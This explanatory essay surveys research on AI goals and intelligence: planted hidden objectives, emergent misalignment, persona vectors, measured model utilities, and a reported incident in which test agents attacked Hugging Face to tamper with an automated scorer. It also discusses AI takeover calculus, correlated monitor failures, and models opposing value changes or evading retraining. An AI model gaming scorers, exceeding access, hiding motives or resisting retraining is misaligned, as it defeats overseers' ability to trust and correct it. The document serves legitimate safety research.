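Much older evidence of shared representations comes from *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compared independently trained networks and found that some features appeared reliably in several of them, while others did not. Groups of units often covered the same range of features even when individual units did not match across networks. Pope also cites work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, which would be very difficult if each network represented the world in its own way. These comparisons mostly involve networks with similar designs and data, so they don't show that every intelligent system would develop the same representations.

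Even if two agents agreed completely about the world, that wouldn't make them agree about what to do. A burglar and a locksmith, for example, need much the same understanding of locks but use it for different purposes. Meta Motivo is a clearer case, because it used exactly the same knowledge for all 45 rewards and behaved differently for each.

Shared knowledge could still make some goals easier to instil, which is why Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that AI systems learn concepts such as honesty early on. But he accepts that an AI could know what honesty means without caring about it.

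Having every AI in the same small region also has a disadvantage. Kaushik and colleagues ask whether networks that converge will share biases and failures as well as abilities. Suppose developers use five AI monitors to look for dangerous behaviour, and each misses 10% of cases. If the misses are independent, all five will miss only one case in 100,000. If the monitors always miss the same cases, all five will miss one case in ten, the same as a single monitor.

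### Must a small region be a safe one?

If the minds we can build fill only a small region of possible minds, they might be humanlike, or safe, or neither. In a November 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI systems built with current methods have alien motives, even though they learn from human text. He denies that alien motives are enough to make these systems catastrophic.

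His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts match in every case that came up in training but differ in some others. The safety risk depends on where they differ. If schmonesty counts acting in a play as lying, the AI might refuse to help with a drama class, which would be strange but harmless. If it permits lying to anyone who has ever told the AI something false, the AI could deceive most of the people it works with. People also differ in how they apply honesty to unusual cases, and we still trust many of them.

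Carlsmith expects small differences like these to matter less when an AI uses a concept to rule out actions than when it tries to maximize that concept. An image classifier can work with a slightly odd concept of a cat, but using it to search for the most catlike image possible might produce something no person would call a cat. An AI that uses schmonesty to reject certain plans is more like the classifier, and one that tries to fill the future with whatever it values most is more like the search.

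He also breaks down the decision to seize power into four factors: how satisfied the AI is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the actions a takeover requires, how much it dislikes failing, and how much it wants the power. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI values success at 10, failure at −6, and its best permitted option at 1, and that its aversion to the necessary actions subtracts 4 whether or not it succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, trying to seize power is worth 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, so the AI stays within the rules. With a 90% chance, trying is worth 9 − 0.6 − 4 = 4.4, so the AI tries.

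The calculation is the same whether the AI wants power for a human reason or an alien one. A mind that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another, so the region an AI occupies can't by itself make it safe. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what AI systems can do as well as shape what they want.

Humanlike motives wouldn't guarantee safety either. If an AI has a huge number of ways to take over, forbidding it to lie or break the law may just lead it to choose a way that requires neither. Carlsmith notes that this worry, if it is sound, applies even to an AI with excellent human ideals. People with ordinary human minds have also seized power, most of them with far fewer opportunities than a superintelligence might have.

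Alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict when it gets its first real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to limit this difference. They could finish raising an AI's abilities before giving it any dangerous opportunities, then keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, a task with a real opportunity to seize power would look just like one from training. That would help with an AI whose odd motives happen to fit its training, but an AI that was deliberately hiding its motives could still look for differences the developers had missed.

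## What experiments on language models show about their goals

Researchers now deliberately give language models hidden motives, partly to practise finding them. These models also let researchers test claims about goals that earlier writers could discuss only with imaginary machines. For example, they can measure whether a model given an odd aim loses ability and whether its other aims change. Most of the experiments concern tendencies, such as flattering users or giving dangerous advice, rather than a final goal that a model makes long plans to reach.

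### Planting an unusual aim

If unusual aims were hard to combine with general ability, a model that acquired one should become noticeably worse at other things. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. Every version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. An AI investigator that could only chat with them identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, even with ten guesses per attempt.

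The evidence about ability is more limited. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well three of the versions followed instructions. On average, these versions kept 95.4% of the original model's performance, though they sometimes invented facts and wandered off the subject. But the test covered only one kind of ability, and the three versions had mild quirks, such as optimism and self-promotion.

The idea of training on documents came from a 2025 Anthropic study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective so that auditors could try to find it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists what that study and ten similar ones measured. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can study it.) According to the list, Marks and colleagues reported how reliably the model showed the planted behaviour, but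 not whether it had lost knowledge or become worse at conversation.

Wang and colleagues found that the loss in performance depends heavily on the training method. They took 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models scored 85.7% as high as the original model. They then taught the original model the same rules by training it on pairs of better and worse answers instead, and the new versions scored significantly higher. Since both sets of models learned the same rules, the rules can't have caused the whole loss.

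In another experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They further reduced the damage to the model's other abilities by averaging its parameters with the original's. For one model with a bias about patients' ages, giving the original more weight in the average raised accuracy on other medical questions from 82% to 97% of the original's. The bias was as common as before when the biased model made up 80% of the mixture, but at 60% it was too rare to meet the researchers' standard.

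These results fit the claim that a goal adds no extra difficulty, at least for modest aims. In every case, though, the researchers added the aim to an already capable model, so the results show that a model can keep its existing abilities when it is given a new aim. They are weaker evidence that developers could train a model to high ability if it had the odd aim from the start, because the aim might then affect what it learned.

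### When one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model therefore seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the person writing them.

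After Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code, it also gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't about code. This would not have happened if each of the model's values could change without affecting the others. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

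In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models and collected more than a million responses. Their main test has models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the model would do after someone betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) trained on secure code responded that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the other person with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

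The models usually learned to write insecure code before the misalignment appeared. Stopping the training at that point avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the new skill on average, so Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to overtraining. That makes it easier to prevent, but it doesn't explain why too much training on code changes what a model says about friendship. The study also had only two runs per model, and the language model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with a second model.

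A newer study separates the kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of data, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then measured eight kinds of behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

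$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

A model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because its deception rate rose by half of the remaining distance to 100%. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The last column shows the change in performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

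| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

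The behaviours clearly tend to rise together, but they can also change separately, so "misaligned" is a poor description of what a model has learned. Gemma-4-31B, for example, became much more deceptive and otherwise hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of trained models that got identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

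The last column gives further evidence about how much ability the models lost in training. Six of the eight stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores, although several had become considerably more harmful. However, the tests don't measure all of the damage. All of the models gave a smaller share of coherent answers after training, and for Llama-3.3-70B the share fell by 11 percentage points.

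Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. It may be unusually resistant, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method adjusted too little of its unusual architecture. They trained each model only once on each dataset and relied on two language models to judge the answers, with one person checking the judges. Training on insecure code produced, on average, no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions in these models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found no consistent effect in models of this size.

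It is less clear how deep the change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost instantly, but much of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A disposition that changes this easily doesn't look much like the fixed final goal of a paperclip maximizer.

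Further training that seems to remove a bad aim from a model may only teach the model when to show it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless further training could erase a planted behaviour and leave the model's ability intact. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which such training only hid emergent misalignment. The models passed general tests and still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their earlier training.

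### A few directions inside the model

Researchers have traced some of these changes to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes a text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the part of these lists that goes with a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. Researchers average the activations from answers that show the trait, average those from answers that don't, and subtract:

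$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in honest ones. The persona vector for flattery would be the difference, (4, 0). Researchers could add a multiple of this vector to the activations to make the model flatter more, or subtract it to make it flatter less. They could also watch the first number for signs that the model was starting to flatter more.

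*Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen and colleagues found that the further training had moved a model along the vector for a trait, the more strongly the model showed that trait. They proposed screening training data for examples that would move a model toward bad traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), two groups found that adding a persona direction to a model's activations induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations directly.

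Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before any harmful training. He ran the same answer through the open model Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and identified the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

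He then blocked these directions while training the model on harmful data, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the directions to a model that had not been trained on harmful data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Nadaf's results with insecure code also conflict with earlier work. Models trained on the plain version of the code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, while those trained on the version presented as educational did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o.

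Other work supports the idea that a model's earlier training shapes how misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used only a model's activations from before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites experiments by Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different narrow data learned nearly the same direction. Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one, which would be another case of simplicity bias.

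Models don't have a single internal control for harmful behaviour, though. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found directions that different kinds of harmful training only partly share. It also found that training a small set of added parameters moved models towards the harmful persona, whereas training all of the parameters moved them away from it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a manual inspection of the internal features that had changed most, the majority of which had no obvious connection with alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that similar directions in two models needn't come from the same components.

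*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to represent many distinct characters as well as making it play a darker one. Models trained this way used the ends of rating scales more and the middle less. If this damage accounts for most of the effect, some of the behaviour that looks like new values is a loss of subtlety.

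Whichever account is right, developers can't adjust these models' values one at a time. A plausible reason is that models learn about people from text, in which someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is unlikely to be kind and honest elsewhere. The values of a model trained on very different text might be connected differently. Developers also can't set a model's goal with persona vectors, because turning one up makes the model more reckless or more likely to flatter without giving it an outcome to aim for.

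### Do larger models agree on what they want?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values that 23 language models already had, rather than change them as the earlier experiments did. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed a model two of these and required it to name the one it preferred. Because the order of the options sometimes influences a model's choice, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

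They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the model's choices. Since models don't always answer the same way, each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1, and the model should prefer the first outcome about 84% of the time.

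More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by tossing coins. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another, and their preferences between gambles were closer to what expected utility theory predicts.

More capable models were also less favourable to gaining power by coercion and more opposed to future changes in their own values. If these measurements are right, a language model's capability is some evidence of what it prefers, contrary to the independence claim. But intelligence itself may not be the cause. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learned from overlapping data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally capable models with very different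 training.

There are good reasons to doubt that the method measures goals. A program that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would have perfectly consistent preferences without pursuing any goal. A language model's answers could likewise be consistent because it favors sentences that sound nicer. Combining answers from both orders of the options can also hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option listed contradicts itself every time the order changes, but the method records it as indifferent.

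Mazeika and colleagues partly address the first doubt by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities guide other answers, but it covers only what models say. An agent's actions when something is at stake would be better evidence of its goals.

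The best-known result needs particular care. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly. To get this ratio, they assumed that the utility of saving $N$ lives is $a \ln N + b$, and fitted $a$ and $b$ for each country. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

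$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

A gap of 2.3 between the two values of $b$ gives a ratio of about 10 when $a = 1$, but a gap of only 0.23 is enough when $a = 0.1$. So a ratio of 10 could mean that the model strongly favours one country, or it could reflect a different fault, in which the model has only a slight preference but gives little weight to the number of lives.

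### Consistent aims or erratic mistakes

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is dangerous because everything it does serves one aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like that. They separated each model's errors into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error consists of bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error.

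One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

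Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

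Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 has a fifth of the total error and is less erratic, yet its incoherence is 75%. For someone worried about a catastrophe, the amount of consistent error (bias) may matter more than its share of the total.

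Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimize a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change over time. But this argument only counts possible systems, and training doesn't draw from them at random. Their other explanation, that small random deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, is more convincing. When they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again, but it could learn to notice and correct its mistakes.

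The biggest limitation is that the main tasks had clear correct answers and training had not rewarded models for anything else. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will then learn it more reliably.

This work conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it may seem to. *Utility Engineering* measured how consistently models rank descriptions of outcomes, while this work measured how consistent their mistakes are when they repeat a task. A person can have settled political opinions and still make different mistakes each time they fill in a tax return. Similarly, a model with stable preferences could be too erratic to act on them over a long project, and it would become more dangerous if developers made it more reliable.

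### A predictable aim that nobody intended

An incident in July 2026 looked much less like an industrial accident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part over several days. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

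Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, but they still sought a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks or to gain access that they could share. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

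Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents to care about the scorer in this way, but the aim is far from arbitrary. Training rewards models for high scores, so an interest in whatever produces the scores is one of the first unintended aims someone might predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a milder example, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Like the agent that went right instead of looking for the coin, these systems learned something closely related to the intended goal.

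A mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would be very unlikely to care about how OpenAI scores a hacking test. The incident is therefore evidence that training produces goals from a small, structured region of that space, though it also suggests that this is not reassuring. The incident also helps developers prepare, because they can look for an interest in scores, remove impossible tasks and avoid rewarding cheating, whereas they could hardly prepare for every possible goal.

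The evidence about motive has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, which were so long that AI agents, often unreliable ones, had to do much of the analysis. A model's written reasoning may also omit some causes of its behaviour. A single internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, so the 700 agents are not 700 independent cases.

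The motive is also somewhat more complex than a desire for a high score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get the other agents information about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own result would have had little reason to do. They may have come to care about the group's success, or simply taken on the group's project as their task. The records of one incident can't show which of these aims the agents would keep in other circumstances, or whether any of them is a final goal.

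### Far more intelligent systems

Trends among current models are a shaky basis for predictions about much more capable ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters, so someone who had tested only smaller models on insecure code would have thought the problem rare. Domingues and colleagues found the least misalignment in the two newest models they tested. Later models will be more vulnerable if the first pattern continues and less vulnerable if the second does. Neither study shows which pattern will matter more in a system far beyond the range of models it tested.

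Another limitation is that the models learned from human text, mostly through similar methods, so their shared values and the way bad habits spread in them may come from that text and not from intelligence itself. Experiments on such models can't show whether a system that learned mainly from its own experience would have human-like connections between honesty, kindness and careful work.

Experiments on current models cannot refute the existence claim either. Even if researchers failed to give a language model some strange goal without harming its abilities, an agent with a different design might still have both the goal and the abilities. Successful attempts show only that a goal is compatible with the model's level of ability. The argument that a planner can use any scoring rule remains the main reason to extend the claim to much greater intelligence.

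Persistence is the hardest of the claims to test in advance. In most of these experiments, people changed a model's aims by retraining it, and the model had no realistic way to prevent that. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models expressed more opposition to having their values changed, but said this didn't show that present models actively resist such changes. A far more intelligent system might understand the purpose of the retraining, foresee its effects and have some way to avoid it. Its answers to a questionnaire would be weak evidence of how it would respond to retraining, especially if it had a reason to hide its preferences.
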